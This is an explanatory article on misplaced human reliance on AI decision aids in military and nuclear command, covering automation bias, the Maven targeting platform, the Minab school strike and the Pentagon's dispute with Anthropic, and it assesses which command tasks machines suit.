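# Misplaced reliance on AI decision aids in strategic command and control

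## What is an AI decision aid in strategic command, and when is reliance on it misplaced?

Strategic command and control comprises the people, procedures and systems through which national leaders and top commanders receive warning of threats, plan and choose responses, and direct their forces, including nuclear forces. Their decisions can start, widen or end wars. An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives them an assessment, a forecast or a recommended action, which they may accept or reject. (Military texts usually call it an "AI decision-support system".) The aid does not fire weapons itself, but it can change what a commander believes about a radar blip or which options reach a president. Reliance on an aid is misplaced when people use it for a task, or to a degree, that its demonstrated performance does not justify.

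### The five functions of nuclear command

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let a president make informed nuclear decisions and have forces act on them in any conditions. NC3 has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, and must meet two competing demands. Forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order.

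The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* had already listed the same five in 2007.

- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear forces. Example: a missile base takes one missile down for repair and keeps the others ready.
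- Planning is the writing and revising of plans for using the weapons. Example: staff at Strategic Command, the US headquarters for nuclear operations, prepare strike options years before anyone might need them.
- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about friendly forces, possible enemies and world events. Example: an infrared satellite picks up the heat of a rocket launch.
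- Decision-making is the review and consultation that takes place when leaders consider using nuclear weapons. Example: the president joins an emergency conference call with senior advisers.
- Force direction is the carrying out of the decision, including a decision to stop. Example: a command post sends submarines a coded order, which Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, calls an emergency action message.

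The Department of Defense describes attack warning, a part of situation monitoring, as a process with four steps. First, sensors detect and report an event. Second, analysts and computers combine the reports with intelligence. Third, automated displays show the event while staff telephone the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, judges how likely it is that North America is under attack. The aim is to have two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Software is involved in nearly all of this process, but the last step includes a person's judgement by design.

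Cortino and Murphy expect these functions to blur together in a crisis, as leaders work under time pressure and try to reconcile conflicting inputs. The boundary of the nuclear system is not sharp either. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a nuclear decision comes at the end of a long process, and that ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems feed into that process. On this view, an AI aid outside the nuclear system can still affect a nuclear decision, and Shanahan worries that leaders may not know it has shaped their picture of events.

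### Three kinds of aid

The term "AI" covers too many kinds of system to be much use here. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That same month, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) said that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear operations for decades. These statements conflict less than they appear to, because Mishra and Reiner count old rule-based software as AI, while Shanahan seems to mean newer systems. To avoid such confusion, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should name the kind of system they mean, since an objection to one kind often does not hold for another. Three kinds cover most of the systems relevant to command.

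Detectors classify sensor data. A missile-warning program, for example, applies rules to satellite or radar readings to identify a launch and its path, then passes the result to human operators for validation. A program with fixed rules always produces the same output from the same readings. Newer detectors learn from examples instead, such as a vision model that finds tanks in drone footage. Both kinds output a label, and people can usually find out later whether it was correct. Testers score an aid against the ground truth, which is the correct answer established later or from an outside source.

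Optimisers rank or schedule. They take a set of options and a measure of success, then search for the option with the best score. Staffs have had decision-support software since the 1970s, as Wood and colleagues note, and one of its jobs is to rank courses of action, meaning the options that a staff prepares for a commander to compare. Nuclear planning even supplies a ready-made measure. The Department of Defense calls it damage expectancy and computes it in two steps:

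probability of arrival = weapon reliability × chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch × chance of getting through enemy defences

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Suppose the three terms in the first line are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of arrival is then about 0.65. If a weapon that arrives has a 0.85 chance of doing the required damage, the damage expectancy is about 0.55, and a program could compare thousands of pairings of weapon and target on that figure. Reliability comes from test data, but the other two terms in the first line depend on what an enemy does in a war that nobody has fought. The formula also has no term for whether the strike would widen the war, which is what the leader most needs to weigh. An optimiser can therefore correctly find the pairings with the highest damage expectancy without accounting for that risk.

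Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. They summarise reports, draft briefings, answer questions and propose plans in words. This range makes them attractive but also hard to score. A detector's report of a launch is either true or false, whereas a two-page assessment of why a rival has moved its submarines may be partly right, right for bad reasons, or impossible to check until the archives open. Shanahan adds that text from such a model can pass into a broader assessment without attribution, so that a commander relies on the model without having chosen to.

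Fielded products combine detection, ranking and drafting. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches a system that fuses intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the system produces new options using aircraft already nearby and warns that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The analyst sees the results of all three functions on one screen, though the evidence for each may differ greatly in quality.

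### How far into the decision the aid reaches

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split any task into four stages that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In a missile warning, a satellite acquires information by recording heat. Analysis identifies the source as a ballistic missile and estimates where it is heading. Selection lists or ranks the possible responses, and action sends the order. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a command might automate all of its sensing but leave the choice of response entirely to people.

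Decision aids mostly work at the analysis and selection stages. A machine that carried out the order on its own would no longer be an aid. A person still makes the final choice, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems structure the set of options before that person is involved. For example, an officer may choose freely among three responses to an attack that was wrongly identified at the analysis stage.

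An aid's role consists of the task people give it, when in the decision its output arrives, and how much weight they intend to give that output. The same detector has one role when an analyst uses it to decide where to look and another when it alerts a president to incoming missiles.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for reliance predates modern AI. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) used evidence from aviation and other fields to distinguish use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not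 automated.

False alarms are the usual cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to neglect of the base rate, which is how often an event occurs overall. If real attacks are extremely rare, most alarms from even a very good detector will be false, and its operators will learn to ignore it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or distrust it but be too busy to do without it. Reliance is appropriate when trust matches what the automation can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust, where trust exceeds the machine's capability, leads to misuse, while distrust, where trust falls short of it, leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for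 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators distrusted automatic controllers that could have helped them and rejected them.

For command, Lee and See's idea of specificity matters more than calibration on average, which is not enough on its own. Functional specificity means that a person trusts each part of a system according to what that part can do. An analyst using the all-in-one screen described above would need it to trust the vehicle detector and doubt the forecast of enemy intentions. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when circumstances change the machine's capability, for instance when an exercise turns into a crisis.

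For a single piece of advice, there are four possible results:

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The aid helps | Disuse: the officer discards a correct answer |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse: the officer adopts the error | The officer catches the error |

The bottom right cell is slightly too favorable, since an officer who rejects one wrong answer may replace it with another. The table also classifies decisions in hindsight. Someone who follows a well-tested aid and gets the rare bad answer has made a misuse error by the table's definition, even though relying on the aid was reasonable.

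Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, measured how often people agreed with an aid that was wrong and disagreed with one that was right. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present, after an aid had given its verdict. The probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, whether the aid's overall accuracy was 60%, 75% or 90%. In related experiments, participants answered before seeing the aid's verdict, then chose whether to earn rewards on their own answers or on the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid was far better, 81% still chose their own answers.

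The timing of the advice seems to determine which mistake people make, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from separate studies that measured different things, and some of the 0.27 must come from soldiers that neither the person nor the machine could detect.

Two tendencies lie behind the error cells. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe its two usual forms: errors of commission, in which people act on bad guidance, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the case of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their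 account the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, put their own wrong judgement in its place. (How officers in particular lean is a question for experiments.)

### Too much trust, or the wrong job

Misplaced reliance is sometimes a mistake in the user's thinking, which is how much of the writing on the subject treats it. The Royal Majesty's navigation system did a job that machines do well, and the crew could have caught its failure by checking the ship's position by other means. Training, cross-checks and better displays are sensible remedies for this kind of mistake.

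Suppose a headquarters has a language model with a good record of summarising intercepted messages. It orders its staff to use the model to predict whether a rival leader will back down, a task on which nobody has shown that the model works. An officer who passes the prediction upward is following procedure and need not be credulous. Training on automation bias would not help much, because the officer has no ground truth to check the prediction against before the decision is due. The institution is at fault for assigning the model this task, and the remedy is to withdraw the task or give the output less weight.

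"Abuse" is the closest of Parasuraman and Riley's four terms to this fault, though they were concerned more with automation's effect on the operator's job than with tasks beyond the machine's ability. Later work often does not distinguish the two faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list automation bias among "institutional" failures. Kahn and colleagues mainly blame human error, but make an exception for standing procedures that require operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. That exception deserves more attention than they give it, because procedures in a command system determine most of what an officer does with a machine's output.

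### How a better aid can be the wrong one to follow

Some invented numbers show how an institution could make this mistake in good faith. An aid gives the right answer in 95% of routine cases and 40% of novel ones. An experienced officer manages 85% and 60%. Novel cases make up 5% of the total. Over 10,000 cases:

| | Right in 9,500 routine cases | Right in 500 novel cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
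| Aid | 9,025 | 200 | 9,225 (about 92%) |
| Officer | 8,075 | 300 | 8,375 (about 84%) |

The aid scores much higher overall, and a tester who looked only at that score would recommend that officers defer to it. Yet in novel cases the aid is wrong 60% of the time, against 40% for the officer. Its lead vanishes once novel cases make up a third of the total. If a crisis pushed their share to half, the aid would be right 67.5% of the time and the officer 72.5%. Even at the original 5% share, deferring to the aid is the worse policy if a mistake in a novel case does more than nine and a half times the harm of a routine one, because the aid prevents 950 errors in routine cases but adds 100 in novel ones. A false report of nuclear attack would do far more than nine and a half times the harm of a misfiled ship.

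Following the aid in routine cases and the officer in novel ones would give 9,325 right answers, the best score available, but only if someone could reliably recognise novel cases on sight. An officer who spots 80% of the novel cases and mistakes 10% of the routine ones for novel would override the aid 1,350 times, and only 400 of those cases would be novel. The overrides would gain 80 right answers and lose 95, so this officer would make 15 more errors than one who never overrides the aid. A command that scored its staff by counting errors alone would therefore teach them to defer to the aid.

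Experience has the same effect, because the officer meets nineteen routine cases for every novel one and builds trust mostly on the routine ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. This aid would look consistently accurate during a long, quiet peace.

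## Where are AI systems used in strategic command today?

The best-documented AI aids in strategic command are American, and they are mostly used for intelligence and planning for conventional war. Much of the public record on AI in nuclear command consists of speeches about what commanders intend to do, which are weak evidence of what their staffs use now.

### Nuclear command in the United States

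The United States is rebuilding its nuclear command system while it decides what AI should do there. Many parts of the system were built on analog technology and are only now becoming digital (Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). Digital equipment makes AI easier to add but also exposes the system to new kinds of cyberattack. The head of Strategic Command leads the work, though Hays finds that too many responsibilities remain split among other organisations.

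*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that newer AI could improve how the semi-automated early-warning systems process, verify and present their data, but this is only a possibility. Air Force and Space Force officers also described future uses at a 2025 symposium that TWZ (2025) attended, saying AI could help nuclear staffs with intelligence processing, maintenance and logistics. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is also starting to be used to predict launches before they happen.

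Nuclear AI does not seem to be a priority at the Pentagon. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that it was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They gave cybersecurity for NC3 as an example of nuclear work that continues. One reason, according to Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, is that people who work on nuclear weapons had plenty of other problems and wondered why they should take up AI at all.

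Successive heads of Strategic Command have sounded more enthusiastic about AI. General Anthony Cotton said in October 2024 that AI "will enhance" nuclear command and control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He suggested it could automate data collection and speed up sharing with allies. In the same speech, he asked for research into cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the indirect entry of AI into nuclear decisions, which is close to Shanahan's worry about ordinary intelligence systems.

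Cotton's written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, was more specific about what was missing. He said Strategic Command needed data scientists and computing platforms at several levels of classification, and still had to "bridge the gap" before it could adopt AI in the nuclear architecture. Cotton also promised that a human would stay in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Read literally, the word "informing" extends this promise to any analysis, from any source, that could shape what a president hears. The promise does not specify what the human has to do, so glancing at a screen and forwarding its contents might be enough to meet it.

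Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has continued the push. At the command's symposium in August 2026, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the projects running alongside NC3 modernisation, as Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. In another speech that month, he warned that the enemy's AI could speed up cyberattacks and targeting, leave commanders less time to decide and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026). Cotton had presented AI as a way to make decisions faster, and Correll's warning suggests one reason commanders may feel they have no choice but to use it.

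### The Maven Smart System, from sensor to screen

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, and increasingly for command in general. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The software company Palantir then built the current platform. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes how the system works, based partly on Palantir's public demonstrations.

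1. Data arrives from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Example: a satellite photographs the launcher, and a receiver picks up a radio transmission from the same spot.
2. Vision models trained on millions of labelled images find and classify the objects. Example: a model labels the vehicle a missile launcher. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* treats this recognition software, Maven ATR, as one of many feeds into the larger platform.
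3. The screen displays the results. Example: a yellow box marks the launcher as a potential target, while blue outlines mark friendly troops and no-strike zones nearby.
4. A program named the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon for each target. Example: it pairs the launcher with a particular aircraft and bomb.
5. A person decides. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story.

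Maven combines a detector with an optimiser, and by the fourth step it proposes actions as well as describing the world. Choosing a better bomb will not correct an outdated database entry that lists a warehouse as a barracks.

Maven Smart System grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that every US combatant command has it. These commands are the top headquarters for a region or type of operation, and they include Strategic Command. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which brings stable long-term funding, and wrote that AI-enabled decision-making should be the cornerstone of the department's strategy.

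*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. One system is easier to learn and maintain than ten, but it makes shared-cause errors more likely, where one fault makes several supposedly independent sources wrong at once. When every headquarters reads the same entry on the same platform, their agreement is little evidence that the entry is right.

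People may also stop taking part in some of the earlier steps. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the agency that analyses satellite imagery, described a plan for Maven to begin sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. In remarks reposted by SoylentNews (2026), he said that no human hands would take part in producing or distributing it. If such reports reach Strategic Command, they will be hard to reconcile with Cotton's promise unless someone there reviews them before they shape nuclear advice.

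### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 people can use it to do work that once took more than 2,000. The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, on how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. According to Army Times' summary of the report, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, 20 soldiers matched the workload of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US history.

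This is a comparison between an exercise and a war, which flatters the exercise. It also concerns the volume of work, and a small team could match a large one on volume while making more mistakes. The number 1,000 turns up in several other claims about Maven's speed, and they are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tactical decisions an hour | The Army's goal for a commander using the system, as Army Times reports | 3.6 seconds |
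| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Maven's capacity, by Whitworth's account in Tom's Hardware | 3.6 seconds |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | US strikes on the first day of the 2026 war against Iran | About 86 seconds at most |

Only the strike figure comes from combat. If a cell of 20 people did handle 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. In that time, an analyst could confirm that a yellow box surrounds a vehicle, but could rarely find out whether a building's use has changed since someone last checked.

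### Iran and the Minab school

The war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was Maven's largest known test. After three weeks the US campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026), but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. The United States may not record whether AI contributed to a given strike, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without such records, nobody could calculate how often the AI was wrong.

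On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Iran puts the number of children at 168). The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March and has kept its report secret. Officials involved in the investigation described its findings anonymously to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

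By that account, the main targeting database had been wrong about the site for years. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The database therefore still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

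The officials say Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They also say some staff at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

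The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that no available reporting establishes that a machine chose to bomb the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that humans kept the final decision on every target. A staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake, but they would have worked more slowly, leaving more time in which someone might have looked at a recent photograph.

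If the officials are right, Minab is a clear case of misplaced reliance. Staff counted on Maven for a check that nobody had shown it could perform, and they took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which Kahn and colleagues would call an error of omission. But better-trained operators would have fixed only part of the problem. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, and the officials could not say whether a review would have led to a warning.

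Anonymous descriptions of a secret report deserve some caution, especially when several institutions have an interest in where the blame falls. The officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release had come to light by early December.

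### Language models and dependence on a supplier

The language models on military networks are largely commercial products. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified US government networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Reuters reported that Claude also became part of Maven. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in Iran, but it remains unclear how much of that work was done by Claude and how much by Palantir's other software.

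By then the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted it available for every lawful use. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military nevertheless used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran after the talks had collapsed.

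The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both actions, with opposite results.

- In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that a company openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit that definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.
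- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue there covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that motive did not matter.

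Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the ban remains in effect.

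Two days after that filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". By then he had expanded his complaint, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits the company names.

The Pentagon has a real problem, whatever the merits of the designation. A supplier can train limits into a model that the customer cannot easily inspect or remove, and a commander might discover one in the middle of an operation. The majority opinion accepted this fear as reasonable. Anthropic can answer that it stated its limits openly, so customers can plan around them.

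If another supplier's model replaces Claude, it may answer the same question differently, so what officers had learned about when to trust Claude would not carry over. Testers would have to start again, with fewer people. The Brennan Center for Justice found in March 2026 that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, according to the article that SoylentNews reposted.

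Dependence on Palantir is greater, because Maven is the platform that other companies' models plug into. Some former senior officers now work for Palantir inside Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. People familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. This difference may have led to deaths at Minab.

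### China, Russia, Britain and France

Much less is known about other nuclear powers. A government that used AI in its warning system would have good reasons to hide it, so official silence is hard to interpret.

China agreed publicly with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The agreement places almost no limits on decision aids, because a leader could keep sole control of the launch order while depending on an AI system to judge whether an attack was under way. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, which expresses an ambition but does not show what its missile forces have installed.

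Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering retaliation if the leadership was dead. The clearer evidence of newer AI comes from the war in Ukraine. According to a CSIS analysis cited in the article that SoylentNews reposted, Russian forces there strike about 300 targets a day with unmanned systems and feed the data they collect into the AI platforms Platform-GNS and Avtomat. Both are used in a conventional war, so they are not evidence that Russia's nuclear command uses anything similar.

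Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Both belong to NATO, which bought a version of Maven in March 2025. Their officers in alliance headquarters may therefore come to depend on the same American supplier, and on whatever data its customers put into Maven, even if their national nuclear systems stay entirely separate.

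## Which command tasks can a machine be trusted with?

A headquarters can use the same software to route a convoy and to predict a rival leader's next move, but good results with convoys are weak evidence about rivals. A task suits a machine when it meets five conditions:

1. People can check the results against the ground truth.
2. The data behind the machine resemble the cases to come.
3. The people in charge agree on the objective and can state it.
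4. Nobody is shaping the inputs.
5. People can undo the errors.

Everyday weather forecasting does well on nearly all of these. Forecasters find out within days whether it rained, they have decades of measurements from the same atmosphere, and nobody can fake the weather. Even so, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weather is reliably predictable only about a week ahead.

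### What fails without each condition

Checking matters most because it can reveal that another condition has failed. If a route planner's maps go out of date, convoys arrive late and someone notices. A forecast that a rival will back down if the United States mobilises can't be checked this way. If the rival backs down, he may have intended to all along, and if the president decides not to mobilise, the forecast is never tested. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few combat models other than those based on physics have ever been adequately validated.

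Testers also need many cases in which they can check the machine's answer. If a machine's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n unrelated cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect record, the highest plausible error rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large. A machine must therefore get about 3,000 cases right in a row before testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A route planner could work through that many simulated journeys quickly. But a machine that had correctly forecast 20 nuclear crises might still have an error rate as high as 14%, and there have not been many more crises to test it on.

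Machines that learn from data tend to fail in settings unlike those the data came from. Models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains did well until 2020, when the COVID pandemic changed people's habits. A war would change habits more abruptly. A model of how a rival's submarines move in peacetime might become useless on the first day of fighting, which is when commanders would most want it. Some events are too rare to learn from even in peacetime. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of uprisings to use as examples, far fewer than there are recorded weather events.

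The objective matters because a machine needs a score to rank options by. A convoy commander can ask for the fastest route that avoids weak bridges, and nobody will dispute that objective. In a crisis, one adviser may care most about an ally's survival and another about avoiding war, and the leader may not know how much risk to accept until the decision has to be made. The software will still rank the options, using whatever score its developers specified.

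Enemies distort an aid's inputs by hiding, sending false signals and parking decoys where satellites will see them. They can also respond to the aid itself. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect that if AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. People on the same side can distort the inputs too, by sending headquarters the numbers it hopes to see. An aid's score on undistorted data is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in war.

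Finally, a command can tolerate an aid that is often wrong if its errors are easy to undo. A dispatcher can turn a misrouted truck around, and an analyst can correct a bad summary, though only before a commander acts on it. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and even very good average accuracy is little comfort when one error could start a war.

### Six tasks compared

The table applies the conditions to six tasks that a command might give to a machine.

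| Task | Can people check the results? | Do the data resemble the cases to come? | Is the objective agreed? | Are the inputs free of manipulation? | Can people undo errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning routes | Yes, within hours or days | Mostly | Yes: time, fuel and safety | Mostly, away from the enemy | Usually |
| Sorting sensor data | Usually, by looking again | In peacetime, less so in war | Yes: the correct label | Not in war | Yes, before anyone acts on the label |
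| Summarising reports | Yes, if someone reads the originals | Mostly | Partly: readers need different details | Partly: a report may contain planted lies | Yes, before the decision |
| Generating courses of action | Feasibility yes, success against an enemy no | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, until orders go out |
| Inferring an enemy leader's intent | Rarely, and often years later | No | Yes: the true intention | No | Only until someone acts on the answer |
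| Choosing a response | No, because the alternatives never happen | No | No | No | Often not |

These answers are for typical cases and can change with circumstances. Warning of nuclear attack, for instance, is a form of sensor sorting, but real attacks are so rare that the task fails conditions that ordinary sorting meets.

Summarising may be less safe in practice than it looks in the table. Somebody has to read the originals to check a summary, and headquarters usually buy summarising tools so that fewer people have to. An officer could compare every twentieth summary with its sources to estimate the error rate, but this would catch only about one in twenty of the mistakes.

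Generating courses of action involves two tasks. The first is checking whether the aircraft have enough fuel and will arrive in time, which a program can do. The second is judging whether the enemy will respond as the plan assumes. This depends on the enemy's intent, and the staff cannot test it before the operation.

A rival's intention is a fact once he has made up his mind, and a machine might get better at identifying it with better data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but argues that the data needed to avoid surprise are often unavailable. How much danger to its own cities a government should accept for the sake of an ally is a value judgment that no data can settle, and Brenner argues that nobody can rely on AI for judgment.

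### Prediction and judgment

The best-known account of this difference comes from economics. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction depends on. Their 2020 paper defines prediction as filling in missing information from available information. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Estimating that a strike has an 85% chance of destroying a bunker is prediction, while deciding whether destroying it is worth 50 civilian lives is judgment.

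Cheap bread makes people want more butter, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think cheap prediction increases the demand for judgment in the same way. A headquarters that receives a thousand predictions a day has a thousand more occasions to decide what matters. If it can settle its judgment in advance, as a precise rule about what to do in each case, a machine can apply the rule many times over. Otherwise, someone must judge each case. The 2020 paper sorts tasks by these two factors:

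| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment is easy to define | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Judgment is difficult | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Inferring intent belongs in the top right cell of the grid because the data are so poor. People are tempted to give the job to a machine because everyone wants the true answer, so the objective is clear and the task looks technical. The grid does not show whether anyone can check the result or undo a mistake, which are two of the five conditions. Placing a warehouse order and launching a retaliatory strike according to a fixed rule could therefore share a cell if both had plentiful data.

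An organisation can sometimes make a task more suitable for AI by standardising reports or keeping records of what happened. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) predicts that militaries that adopt AI will also adopt more institutionalised processes, and will use AI mostly in more institutionalised settings. This works for managing spare parts, but not for nuclear war, because there are too few past cases to learn from.

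In practice, the predictions in a decision are hard to separate from the judgments. A ranked list of strike options depends on weights that someone chose, even though it looks like a set of predictions. A planner who relies solely on a ranking by damage expectancy also accepts the judgment that escalation should have no weight in the choice.

### Vietnam and the body count

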